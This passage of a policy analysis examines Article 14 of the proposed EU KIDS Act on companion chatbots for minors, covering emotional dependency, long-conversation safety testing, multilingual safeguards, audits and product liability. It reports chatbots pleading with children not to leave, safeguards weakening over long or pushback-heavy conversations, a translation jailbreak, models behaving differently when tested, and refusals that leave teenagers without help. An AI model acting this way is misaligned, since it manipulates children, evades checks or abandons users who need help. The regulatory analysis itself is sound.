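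The reported figure does not establish the maximum fine for a breach of Article 14. Stanciuc reported a maximum of 6%, which is the ceiling in the Digital Services Act, calculated on a company's worldwide annual turnover. But chatbot providers would come under the AI Act's supervisors, and that law has different ceilings: €35 million or 7% of turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, whichever is higher for a large company. For a provider with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million at 3%, €120 million at 6% and €140 million at 7%. MEPs who want the duty to deter large companies should make sure the final text specifies which ceiling applies.

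An order to change the product may also matter more than a fine. Galissaire expects the authorities' existing powers of investigation and enforcement to extend to the new duties. Under the AI Act, those powers include making a company correct a system or withdraw it from the market. If a companion chatbot pleads with children at bedtime, an order to stop this would help them sooner than a penalty that the provider could dispute in court for years.

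### Applying the article to three conversations

In Cifrová Ostrihoňová's example, which is the easiest case, a child says goodnight and the companion chatbot generates "I'll be lonely without you". This clearly simulates a personal relationship, because software is not lonely and the sentence makes sense only as part of such a relationship. It is harder to establish that the message is likely to make a child dependent. Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues showed that such farewell messages keep adults talking, but did not show that they make anyone dependent. Roeingh accordingly places a bot that acts upset when a child leaves in the grey area where use begins to turn into reliance.

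That is probably too generous to the provider. The message gives the child nothing she came for and keeps her there by making it feel unkind to leave. If it appeared regularly at the end of conversations, alongside claims to have missed her, an authority would have a good case that the design was likely to create dependency. The case would be much weaker if the line appeared once in 10,000 goodbyes, because a language model will occasionally produce almost anything. The provider could not easily excuse itself by saying that another user had written the character, since it chose to offer that character to children.

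A homework chatbot is a harder case. Suppose a 15-year-old asks for help with chemistry, then writes that she has failed two tests and is afraid to go home. The chatbot replies that this sounds frightening, asks whether she is safe and suggests an aunt or a teacher she could talk to. Article 14 applies because this is a general conversational chatbot, but the reply is unlikely to make her dependent, since it is brief and directs her towards other people.

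If the law banned all feigned emotion, as the summary in Margraf and colleagues suggests, even "I'm sorry you're going through this" might be a breach. A cautious provider could then make the chatbot refuse to discuss feelings and return to the chemistry lesson. That would fail a frightened pupil, and MEPs should make clear in the final text that ordinary sympathy is lawful. The chatbot could still breach the article if it then told her she could always tell it things her family would not understand, and asked her to come back tomorrow.

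In the last case, a boy tells his companion chatbot on Monday that he has thought about suicide. On Tuesday he writes that nothing matters anyway. Without Monday's conversation, Tuesday's message looks like an ordinary complaint about school. Roeingh uses a similar example to show that memory can also be a safeguard. A rule that wiped the chatbot's memory every night would sometimes make it more dangerous.

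The safety exception partly answers this objection. It would let the app keep a note that the boy had disclosed suicidal thoughts and use it to direct him to a crisis line sooner. It should not let the companion open Tuesday's conversation by claiming to have lain awake worrying about him, because his safety does not require that and the message would deepen the simulated relationship. A provider that is allowed to store the information should therefore still be restricted in how it uses it.

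Even so, the exception would be awkward to run. The provider would have to scan every child's conversations to find the few that call for a note, and the notes would be sensitive health data. Some would be wrong, since teenagers quote song lyrics and make dark jokes. A less scrupulous company might argue that because loneliness is a risk factor, its app must remember nearly everything to keep children safe. The exception also appears to allow memory but not require it, so a provider could comply with the memory rule by deleting everything, which would leave the boy less protected. An amendment could require providers to keep a minimal record of serious disclosures for a fixed period and forbid any other use of it.

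### Where attachment becomes dependency

Lawyers for the providers will probably focus on the word "likely" and the missing definition of dependency. Roeingh says a child may return to the same companion, confide in it and find comfort there without obvious harm, and there is no agreed diagnosis for when this becomes dependency. Some attachment also makes a companion useful to a lonely teenager. A provider could try in good faith to follow the law and still not know whether its product was legal.

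Suppose one million minors use a companion and 3% of them become dependent on it. Each child is very unlikely to become dependent, but the design has still made 30,000 children dependent. An authority should assess the risk to the whole group, because the provider makes its design decisions for all its users at once and the duty exists to prevent harm. A provider would naturally prefer an assessment of the risk to an individual child. Someone still has to decide whether 3%, or even 0.3%, is too many.

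One reply is that laws often begin with a general standard and regulators supply the detail later. Dreyer considers Article 28 of the Digital Services Act to have been very vague until the Commission published guidelines in July 2025. The guidelines run to more than 60 pages and cover measures such as private accounts by default and adjustments to recommender systems. The Commission could do the same for Article 14. But the precedent is only partly encouraging, because platforms had already been under the Article 28 duty since 2024 and the guidelines are not binding.

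The KIDS Act itself has a better model in Article 9, which covers social media and video-sharing platforms. Its test is similarly general, forbidding designs intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use. But it also lists particular designs, including autoplay, endless feeds, notifications that pull minors back to the service, and mechanisms that make them lose benefits if they do not return regularly. This makes it easier for a lawyer to advise a client, because whether an app has autoplay can be established without deciding what counts as compulsive use.

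New York relies more on a list of prohibited features. Bot Mutiny counts 12 categories of "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not offer to minors or to users whose age they have not checked, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A list is easier to obey and enforce than a standard, but it goes out of date quickly, and a company can design a new feature that has the same effect as a prohibited one without matching any item.

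The two approaches work best together. MEPs could keep the general duty in Article 14(1)(a) and add a few behaviours that count as breaches unless the provider proves otherwise: pleading when a child tries to leave, claiming to suffer while she is away, or discouraging her from seeing friends. Authorities could then act quickly against the worst designs, such as a chatbot that makes a 13-year-old feel guilty for going to bed, without first settling on a psychological definition of dependency. They would need to argue about thresholds only in doubtful cases.

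### Training, and the age of the child

Article 14 does not expressly address how companies train their models. Roeingh sees this as a potential gap, because training encourages agreeable replies, which can make a chatbot feel like a friend even if nobody designed it to be one.

The gap is narrower than it looks, because the duty covers a system's behaviour as well as its features. If a chatbot pleads with children, its provider has to stop that behaviour, whether it comes from an instruction, a character description or the training data. Because the duty applies to the result, the law also does not need to describe training methods, which change much faster than the EU can amend a regulation. The objection is stronger when one company trains the model and another builds the companion. The second company can add instructions and filter replies, but it usually cannot undo the model's general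 tendency to agree. It would still carry the duty under Article 14, while the model's developer, which is best placed to fix the problem, might carry none unless it offered its own chatbot.

The article also does not distinguish between a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old, though Roeingh notes that the same design may affect them differently. A 10-year-old might half believe that a character goes out for coffee, while a 17-year-old might be practising how to tell her parents that she is gay. The Commission accepted for social media that each age group has its own needs, according to Euractiv, but did not apply this to the duties on chatbots.

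Providers could in principle distinguish between younger and older minors themselves, since a design that is likely to make a young child dependent may not do the same to someone nearly adult, but they might lack the information to do so. Margraf and colleagues explain that the bill favours age checks that protect privacy by revealing only whether a user is above or below a certain age. A provider that checks only whether users are at least 18 will not learn whether a minor is 10 or 17. It would then have to design for the youngest children likely to use the service, making the chatbot more guarded than older teenagers need. An additional threshold, perhaps at 13 or 15, would allow somewhat freer conversation for older teenagers but would require another age check.

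A single standard for all ages is fine for the rule on chatbots that plead with users not to leave, because no age group benefits from the pleading. It is more doubtful for the rule on memory. A 17-year-old preparing for exams could benefit from a tutor that remembers which topics she has mastered, and the rule as described would remove that memory along with the record of her quarrels and fears.

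### Industry's view and proposed amendments

Before the Commission published the bill, OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* called for "more targeted and harmonized youth-safety frameworks" at EU level that would not limit access to beneficial tools. A single regulation for all member states would provide the harmonisation, but whether Article 14 is targeted depends on the product. For a companion app, the rules address the main risk directly. For ChatGPT, the memory rule would also affect a great deal of ordinary schoolwork, such as an essay that a pupil works on over several evenings. Limiting the rule to personal and emotional information would address much of this concern, but providers would then have to separate that information from schoolwork, and an essay about a pupil's own family is both.

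Ambrose (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, was more sceptical. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* warned against moral panic and against copying age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans from social media law. Ambrose preferred transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards against documented harms. The paper concerned American bills and came out a month before the KIDS Act, so it does not assess Article 14. By its criteria, Article 14 does fairly well on design, since it restricts particular features but still lets children use the product. It does worse on age checks, because providers that want to offer adults the full service will have to establish which users are adults.

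Other critics think the duties are too weak. In its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, welcomed the decision to put companions and general chatbots in one framework. It made five recommendations centred on Article 14 and the provisions that determine its scope and effect, and asked for protections that are clearly defined, independently verified and enforceable in practice. Independent verification would be a considerable change because, as Article 14 stands, the company that profits from a child's attachment to a chatbot would also assess, before release, whether that attachment is likely to become dependency.

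## The duty to test and to explain

At the seminar, Cifrová Ostrihoňová stressed testing over weeks of conversation, and McNamara stressed explaining the tests and what the company did about the risks. Testing a product, disclosing the results and answering for a decision are separate duties. Suppose testers find that a companion app pleads with simulated children in 2% of goodbyes. A manager reduces this to 0.5% and then releases the app, because removing the pleading completely would shorten evening sessions. The company has tested the app, and if it publishes the 0.5% figure, parents can compare the app with others. They still will not know why the manager stopped there. To answer for the decision, the manager would have to give that reason to someone with the power to reject it. McNamara's wording includes this third duty, because it covers what the company did after the test. He also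 placed the duty on people rather than companies, although he did not propose penalties for individual managers.

### Safeguards in long conversations

Many safeguards check one message at a time. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer on how chatbots respond to users at risk, notes that OpenAI found its guardrails degrade over many exchanges and that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has publicly described similar difficulties. Users sometimes gradually persuade a model to break its rules. A child could probably do the same without trying, because a month of affectionate messages strongly cues the model to continue in the same tone.

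When companies admit a weakness in their own products, it is probably real, but the admission does not show how large it is. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, measured part of it with 32,555 simulated conversations between 18 chatbots and adolescents aged 13 to 17. They produced 983 variants of 106 scenarios to compare different reactions from the teenager in the same situation, then applied 22 safety criteria. When the teenager pushed back against an answer, as real teenagers often do, failures over diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, and this happened with more than 80% of the chatbots. These figures come from chatbots running without special instructions for talking to teenagers. Because the scenario stayed the same, the pushback probably caused most of the extra failures.

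In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), researchers had a language model play a child aged 7 to 11 who asked five questions in a row. The answers often got worse over the five questions, even from models that had scored well on single questions.

Kaun (2026), of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, summarises older tests in which the group invented three 13-year-olds and held two hours of structured conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model gave harmful replies to 43% of the prompts about mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse. In one case the first harmful reply came after two minutes and the gravest ones after more than an hour, but the testers worked from a list of questions, so the later questions may have been more dangerous. The group then tested the newer GPT-5 and found harmful content in 53% of its replies. Almost all of them (99%) also invited the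 user to continue, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. These figures are weak evidence about ChatGPT today, because a campaign group chose the prompts and OpenAI has since replaced both models. They do show that a new version can do worse than the old one, which is a reason to repeat the tests with every major release.

None of these tests lasted for weeks. They still support Cifrová Ostrihoňová's concern, because safeguards that weaken within an hour are unlikely to recover by the fourth week. But nobody seems to have measured how much further they weaken.

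### Safeguards in 24 languages

Renew Europe said Cifrová Ostrihoňová had pressed the Commission about languages, but did not quote her question or report an answer. Its statement therefore does not show whether the Commission considers testing in several languages part of a provider's duties.

Companies train language models on far more English than Slovak or Maltese, and they probably have more English examples of how distressed teenagers write. A filter can recognise an English phrase for self-harm and miss the Slovak slang for it. Even a sympathetic reply can fail if it directs a girl in Bratislava to an American crisis line.

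The best-known evidence is old and concerns a different problem. Yong and colleagues at Brown University found in 2023 that GPT-4 refused nearly all of a set of harmful requests in English but complied with about half of them when they were translated into Zulu. Newer models have had much more multilingual training, and Zulu is not an EU language. But Irish and Maltese, like Zulu, have relatively little text for a model to learn from. There seems to be no comparable public test of children confiding in a chatbot in the EU's smaller languages, so a company that says its safeguards work equally well in all of them should have to produce its own test results.

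Translating an English test would be a poor substitute. Machine translation produces sentences that Slovak 13-year-olds wouldn't type, and a chatbot may handle those better than real slang. Native speakers, preferably including people who work with teenagers, would need to write some of the scenarios and check the scores.

### Running a test that lasts for weeks

Roeingh asks how a provider can test for harm that may emerge only over time. Testers can do this partly by simulating weeks of use. They write a profile of a user, such as a 13-year-old who has quarrelled with her best friend and uses the app after ten at night, and a second language model plays her. The two systems exchange perhaps 20 messages, she says goodnight, and the testers move the app's clock forward a day. They repeat this for 30 evenings, with the app's memory, notifications and relationship levels switched on.

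The testers should also send the last evening's messages from a new account with no history. If the chatbot pleads with the girl it has talked with for a month but not with the new user, the history probably made the difference. Testers need to run each version many times, because a chatbot can give different replies to the same message.

They also need to test the whole app. Mock and colleagues accessed the chatbots through APIs, which let other software use a model directly. This makes it practical to run thousands of conversations, but the app on a child's phone may add filters, a character, stored memories and notifications, any of which could make it safer or more dangerous than the model alone.

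Researchers often use another language model to score the conversations, because having people read thousands of month-long transcripts is slow and expensive. In *SaplingGuard* (2026), the scoring model receives the full conversation and grades one reply at a time on a five-point scale. It is instructed to judge from the perspective of a vulnerable, impressionable minor seeking validation. A reply gets the top grade if it clearly rejects a harmful premise and offers something healthier, without expressing any "understanding" of the premise.

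A company that trained its chatbot to score well on that scale might make it rather cold. If a girl writes that everyone would be better off without her, the reply should disagree, but it can still acknowledge how bad she feels. The opposite mistake is to reward refusals. *CR4T* (2026) warns that a reply such as "I cannot answer that" can interrupt a young person's search for help and leave them at a dead end. A test that counted only whether a chatbot pleads with children would give full marks to one that refused to discuss feelings. Testers therefore have to score whether the reply helped as well as whether it did harm. Human reviewers should check a sample of the model's scores in each language, because a scoring model can have the same weaknesses in Maltese as the chatbot it judges.

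The simulated child is an obvious weak point. When three people reviewed 100 of the questions generated for *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, they rated 70% as clearly childlike, 26% as having minor issues and 4% as not childlike. That is good enough for a short test, but over 30 evenings small errors could accumulate until the simulation resembled an unusually articulate person who always replied and never got bored. Two agreeable language models may also reinforce each other's responses in ways that an uncooperative teenager would not.

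More fundamentally, a simulated child cannot become dependent on a chatbot. The test can measure how often a chatbot pleads, claims to have missed the user or discourages her from seeing friends, but not how those messages affect a real child.

### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose a chatbot generates a harmful farewell in one of every 500 conversations. The chance that a single conversation doesn't contain one is 0.998, so the chance that none of n independent conversations does is 0.998 to the power of n. This falls to 5% at about 1,500 conversations, so a company that runs 1,500 test conversations has about a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. With 100 conversations, the chance is only 18%.

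Repeating the test in the EU's 24 official languages takes about 36,000 conversations. Even then, if the fault is equally common in every language, the company has a 5% chance of missing it in each, so it should expect to miss it in about one.

Comparing languages takes many more conversations. The company would expect three harmful farewells in 1,500 English conversations and, if they were twice as common in Slovak, six in 1,500 Slovak ones. A difference of three could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling by the usual statistical standard, the company would need roughly 12,000 conversations in each language.

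These figures assume the conversations are independent. Thirty goodbyes from one simulated girl do not count as 30 trials, because the same history influences all of them. If each trial must be a separate month of 30 evenings, with 20 exchanges per evening, 36,000 trials require 21.6 million exchanges.

Mock and colleagues ran about 1,800 conversations with each chatbot, spread over 106 scenarios, or about 17 per scenario. This is a sensible way to find common failures across many situations, but it would have only about a 3% chance of revealing a fault that appeared in a single scenario, in one of every 500 conversations on average.

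A clean test result also doesn't rule out harm. If 1,500 conversations contain no harmful farewell, the true rate is probably below one in 500. But if an app has 100,000 child users who each say goodnight once an evening, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 200 of them get a pleading reply each time.

### Who would see the results

At present, the company is best placed to see how its chatbot affects children, if it checks. Tech Policy Press' *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety* describes an existing EU duty on developers of advanced AI models to test how their models might affect public health, including mental health, and to reduce the risks. The maker of a small companion app does not take on this duty by renting such a model. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, doubts that the current requirements go far enough and contrasts them with the strict rules for medical devices and toys.

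The AI Office can now ask the model developers for more. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory once the office's full powers took effect in August 2026. With access, the office's staff could run their own conversations instead of relying on a company's summary. But national authorities would oversee many companion apps, and they may have nobody able to run such a test.

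On 31 August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act, the first time it had done so for an AI chatbot, and gave it four months to comply, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI will have to assess ChatGPT's risks, pay for a yearly independent audit and publish reports on both, though it may remove confidential material. Approved researchers can apply for data. The Commission can also require a company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms, which is close to what McNamara asked for. OpenAI might still argue that a child's conversation about loneliness has little to do with search. Most companion apps are too small for these rules, which start at 45 million monthly users in the EU.

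The EU KIDS Act would extend scrutiny to the smaller apps. Its risk assessments and monitoring should produce records, and the supervising authority is the obvious body to receive them. The authority will learn much more from the test conversations, the scores and a list of what the company changed than from a statement that the risk is low. MEPs could require those items in the text of the Act.

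The assessments and monitoring would not by themselves give parents or the public any results. Independent researchers would also still have to work mostly from outside the companies, by opening accounts and recording what happens. They can find a good deal this way. BEUC and its partners tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI with the profiles of vulnerable users, and found that Replika had strong guardrails but fostered dependency. Replika would probably have passed a test that looked only for forbidden content. But outsiders cannot see which designs a company rejected or how its real users behave. The European Policy Centre's *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* points out that many harms from AI companions occur in private conversations and affect users unevenly, which makes existing rules hard to enforce.

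This is the best argument for the independent verification that the Future of Life Institute wants. The US Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a bill introduced in June, would require child safety by design and independent audits of certain AI systems. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, recommends mandatory transparency so that the public can build evidence and oversee the companies independently. An auditor could check a company's tests without having to approve the product before launch, which Macron's idea of pre-certification would require.

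Parents need much less detail than an auditor. They will not read 36,000 transcripts, and in the French survey many parents did not know how often their children used AI. A sensible arrangement would give them a short summary of what the company tested, in which languages, how often the chatbot failed and what the company did about it. The authority would get the full record.

### Trade secrets, costs and tests that companies learn to pass

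Companies will object to publishing test records because some reveal trade secrets. A full record could include the chatbot's hidden instructions, its filter settings and unreleased features. But a competitor would learn very little from the fact that an app pleaded with children in 0.5% of Slovak conversations. The authority can receive the secret material in confidence, while the company publishes its methods, its failure rates and the changes it made. The authority should decide what stays confidential, because a company with bad results has an incentive to call them secret.

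The cost objection is stronger for small firms. If each of the 21.6 million exchanges cost one cent, including the simulated child and the scoring, the full test would cost €216,000. That would be a negligible expense for OpenAI but could put a company with five employees out of business. Such a firm could start with short conversations in every language, and run the month-long version only where it had many young users or the short test had found a problem. It could also offer the app to minors only in languages it had tested. Public bodies could pay for shared scenarios, so that each company did not have to hire its own child psychologists for languages such as Maltese.

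A simpler product also needs less testing. If the app ends every evening with a fixed "Good night", the firm doesn't need to run 1,500 conversations to check how it says goodbye. A firm that wants its chatbot to improvise affectionate farewells to 13-year-olds is choosing a more expensive design and can reasonably be expected to pay for the tests.

Companies may also learn to pass the test without making the chatbot safer. If an authority publishes its scenarios, a developer can train the model on them. The chatbot might then stop saying "I'll be lonely without you" but tell a child that the room feels empty when she leaves. The authority or an independent evaluator should therefore keep some scenarios secret and replace them regularly. Outsiders cannot check whether secret scenarios are fair, but the authority can publish them after it stops using them. Some language models also behave differently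 when a conversation looks like a test, which is another reason to make simulated children as much like ordinary children as possible.

Monitoring after release checks all of this. If the company reports harmful farewells in 0.1% of simulated conversations and an auditor finds them in 2% of a sample of real ones, the simulation is unreliable. The sample would contain children's private conversations, so the auditor should see as few as possible, with names and other identifying details removed. The proposal to exempt micro and small firms from monitoring would remove this check for the companies whose tests are likely to be the most limited.

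Companies may also avoid looking for faults, because a court might later order them to disclose what they found. If testing were voluntary, a company that never simulated the fourth week would have an advantage. Requiring every provider to run a minimum test would remove most of that advantage, and the authority could treat a missing result as a breach in itself.

McNamara's demand for an explanation is useful because a company can fake a good score more easily than a credible account of how it achieved that score. An inspector could ask the manager why the pleading occurred, whether the team changed the training or only blocked a few phrases, and whether evening sessions got shorter afterwards. If they didn't, the inspector should ask what was now keeping the children there.

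## Compensation for families

An inspector who finds that a company ignored its own test results can order it to fix the chatbot, but a family that wants the company to pay for a child's therapy needs to bring its own claim. New liability rules for such claims, which cover software and psychological illness, will apply to products that companies place on the EU market after 9 December 2026.

### What a family has to prove

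In May 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million for failings that included weak age checks, according to BEUC. Such fines go to the state, so a teenager made ill by using Replika would have received none of the money. Compensation covers an individual's losses, such as therapy bills or wages a parent loses by staying home, and that person normally has to sue for it or at least threaten to.

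Under the ordinary law of most European countries, a family must show that the company was at fault, meaning that it took less care than a reasonable company would have. A company would be at fault, for example, if it released an app after tests showed that the app pleaded with children at bedtime. Product liability depends instead on whether the product is less safe than the public can rightly expect, which can be true even if the company was careful.

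On either basis, the family must also prove causation, usually by showing that the child would not have become ill without the company's carelessness or the defect.

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If the burden is on a girl's family and the judge cannot tell whether an app or a bad year at school made her ill, the family loses. A rebuttable presumption shifts some of that risk to the company. Once the family has proved certain other facts, the court treats the disputed fact as true unless the company disproves it.

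### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission adopted its proposal for an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to give people who sue over AI more procedural protection, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). It wanted people harmed by AI to have the same level of protection as people harmed by other technologies (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*). The directive would have kept each country's fault rules but made fault and causation easier to prove.

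Article 3 would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, the AI Act's category for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. A person with a plausible case could have asked for such an order before suing, if the company had already refused to hand over the evidence. If the company then defied the order, the court would have presumed it had breached its duty of care.

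Article 4 contained a rebuttable presumption of causation, but it covered only the link between the company's fault and the AI system's output. The court would have presumed that link once a claimant had proved the fault and shown that it had probably influenced the output. She would still have had to prove that the output injured her. For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption would have applied only if the judge thought the link between fault and output excessively difficult to prove.

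The European Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary, and asked the legal affairs committee, which was in charge of it, to propose rejection, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Axel Voss, the centre-right German MEP who was the proposal's rapporteur, worried about overlap with the new product rules but believed there were enough "loopholes" to go ahead (Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*). On 21 January 2025 he set out a timetable for adopting the directive by February 2026, and a six-week consultation began on 3 February, according to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025). Eight days later the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal.

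The Commission said it withdrew the AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and that it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. Table.Media's *Work program 2025* (2025) described the withdrawal, one of 37 in that year's programme, as a surprise. US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog says American opposition may have influenced the decision, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* mentions the technology industry's push for simpler regulation. The internal market committee's hostility to the proposal makes the Commission's reason credible. But the Commission's view was only a forecast, since neither the full Parliament nor the Council had voted, and Poland, which then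 held the Council's presidency, had wanted to continue.

Critics called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake", while some in the industry hoped it would simplify a patchwork of rules, according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. Enza Iannopollo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought it would change little (Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive*). In April 2025, BEUC and five other organisations wrote to the Commission asking it to start work immediately on new AI liability rules.

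The Commission completed the withdrawal in October 2025 and does not seem to have published the promised assessment. Renew Europe treats the assessment as still to come. The group has no obvious common position on the withdrawal. It mentions the withdrawal in its press release but does not praise it, regret it or call for a new directive.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaced the EU's 1985 product liability law. It settles a long argument by treating software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The developer counts as the manufacturer and is liable for harm caused by defects even if it was not at fault. The directive also covers free apps that a company supplies commercially.

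Compensation is available only for certain kinds of damage, including death and personal injury, which now extends to "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Under the recitals, a doctor must have certified the damage, and it must affect the person's general health and be serious enough that it could require treatment. Depression should qualify, but emotional dependency alone, or months of unhappiness that never became an illness, probably would not.

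A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but she gets more help than before. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court must make the company disclose relevant evidence. The judge can protect trade secrets and can require the company to present complicated material in a form the claimant can understand. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company does not comply, or if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. In cases so complex that proof is excessively difficult, she need only show that the product was probably defective, or that the defect was a likely cause of the damage. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

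A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states have to pass by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). In early December it was unclear how many would be ready. Delay would hurt families, because they cannot normally enforce a directive directly against a private company. A court would have to interpret the older national law in line with the directive as far as the wording allowed. If that failed, the family might have to sue the state for not passing the law.

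The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms that the new rules apply only to products placed on the market after the same date. Replika and ChatGPT came out years earlier, so they stay under the 1985 directive, which has no comparable disclosure rule or presumptions, unless they are substantially modified. A substantial modification turns an old product into a new one, and a software update can qualify. Unless product safety law sets a different test, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the company's original risk assessment did not foresee, and must also alter or increase the danger. A new language model that remembers months of conversation might count, but a bug fix would not. Lawyers will argue about the updates in between, and a family may not know when the company made one.

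The most serious doubt is whether the directive covers a chatbot's words. According to the recitals, information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the content of e-books or media files. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice similarly held under the old directive that a newspaper containing bad health advice was not a defective product, even though a reader had followed the advice and injured herself. A provider could argue that a chatbot's messages, such as "I'll be lonely without you", are also information.

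The family's best answer is that their complaint is about software that generates such messages whenever a child tries to leave. The recitals support this answer. Under them, software can cause damage "through its execution", and a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. This argument should usually work for a repeated pattern such as pleading. It is weaker for a single piece of bad advice, which looks much more like the newspaper column.

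### One family under three sets of rules

Suppose Jule Wagner, a 13-year-old in Leipzig, downloads a companion app that an American company launched in January 2027. Germany has adopted the new product rules on time, and the EU KIDS Act is not yet law. Jule talks to the app every evening until June. By then she is sleeping four hours a night and has stopped going to school, and a psychiatrist diagnoses depression. Her parents spend €7,000 on private therapy, and her father loses €8,000 in wages by staying at home. Including compensation for Jule's suffering, their lawyer values the claim at €25,000.

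The Wagners have conversations from about 150 evenings on her phone, and on 60 of those evenings the app sent messages pleading with her not to leave. They do not know that the company's testers had reported this behavior, or that a manager had decided to keep it.

Under German fault law, the Wagners have to show that the company harmed Jule's health intentionally or negligently. Negligence depends partly on what the company knew or should have known, and the testers' report is in California. Since 1968, German courts have made fault easier to establish by requiring a manufacturer to disprove it once the victim has proved a defect. The Wagners might therefore win without learning about the manager. But they still have to prove the defect, and although a German judge can order a company to produce particular documents, the Wagners cannot normally search its files for evidence.

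They must then prove that the app made Jule ill. According to the recitals of the new directive, national law often requires a high degree of probability, and Germany's standard is among the stricter ones. Jule's marks had started to fall in November, two months before she got the app, and that could be enough to defeat the claim.

An Irish family might have a better chance of compensation, because Irish courts can order much wider disclosure. BEUC argues that in a single market, people's prospects of compensation should not differ between member states.

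Under the new product rules, the company can be liable even if it was not negligent. The psychiatrist's diagnosis establishes the damage. The Wagners can argue that the chatbot was defective because the public does not expect a chatbot to make a 13-year-old feel guilty for going to bed. The company may reply that it intended the app for adults, but a court has to consider foreseeable use, including how children are likely to behave. A notice that the character is not real would not remove the company's liability, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

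The conversations on Jule's phone should be enough to make the claim plausible, so the court would order the company to disclose its test results. The testers' report would be strong evidence of a defect. If the company withheld the report and the court found out, the judge would presume the defect.

Causation is still the hardest part. The directive presumes it when a defect typically causes that kind of damage, which courts judge mainly from similar cases, but there will be few of those in Europe in 2027. The Wagners would do better to argue that proof is excessively difficult. The recitals give two similar examples, linking a medicine to the onset of an illness and explaining the inner workings of an AI system. If the judge agrees, the family need only show that the chatbot's pleading was a likely cause of Jule's depression. The times of her messages would help, especially if she repeatedly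 said goodnight at eleven and was still replying at two. The company would again point to the marks from November, and it might still win.

The company could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. This would probably fail, because De Freitas and colleagues had published their experiments on manipulative farewells in 2025. The company also should not be able to reduce Jule's compensation by blaming her parents for not taking the phone away, since the directive does not allow a reduction for what third parties did or failed to do. National law might let it recover some of the money from the parents afterwards. Compensation for her father's lost wages is less certain than for the therapy costs, because national law decides whether relatives can claim for their own losses.

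The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have been less useful to the Wagners than the new product rules. They would have had to prove fault again, and they probably could not have used its disclosure rule, because the AI Act does not generally class companion apps as high-risk. The presumption of causation might have been available, but only to connect the company's negligence with the pleading. That link is the smaller problem, because the messages are on Jule's phone and the company controls the software. The Wagners most need help connecting the messages with her depression, and the directive would not have provided it.

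Even a good claim may not be worth bringing. The loser in a German court generally pays both sides' costs. Suppose these would be €20,000, much of it for expert witnesses. With a 40% chance of winning €25,000, the Wagners would lose €2,000 on average by suing, because their expected gain is €10,000 and their expected loss is €12,000. With a 50% chance, they would gain €2,500 on average. They break even at about 44%, so a modest change in the rules of evidence could determine whether they sue.

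Families could share some of these costs. The EU's law on representative actions allows approved organisations to sue on behalf of many consumers, and BEUC wants to make it more effective for injuries involving AI. One action on behalf of 500 children could establish that an app was defective, but each family would still need evidence that the defect had made their own child ill.

### What the EU KIDS Act would add

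The EU KIDS Act does not appear to give families a claim of their own, and the European Commission does not mention compensation among the Act's purposes. The Digital Services Act entitles users to seek compensation for losses caused by a breach, and the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a similar right. The AI Act, whose authorities would supervise chatbots, does not. MEPs who want families to be able to sue over a breach of Article 14 could copy the clause from the Digital Services Act.

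The KIDS Act could still help a family indirectly. If the Wagners proved that the app broke Article 14, they could ask the court to presume that the app was defective, on the ground that Article 14 is a mandatory safety rule. The company would probably answer that Article 14 is not a product safety rule, or that it is intended to prevent dependency, not depression. Both objections have some merit, but MEPs could answer them by adding a sentence to the Act stating that Article 14 is a mandatory product safety requirement and is also intended to prevent psychological illness.

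Article 14 would also help answer the objection that a chatbot's words are only information. If EU law treats a chatbot's pleading with children as a design fault in regulatory cases, a company will find it harder to persuade a court that the pleading is only information.

A decision by the supervising authority would also help families, particularly those that cannot afford their own experts. Under the new directive, a court must take a recall or similar intervention into account when deciding whether a product was defective. The intervention does not create a presumption by itself, so the family would still need to use the authority's findings to prove the breach.

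### The case for a new liability law

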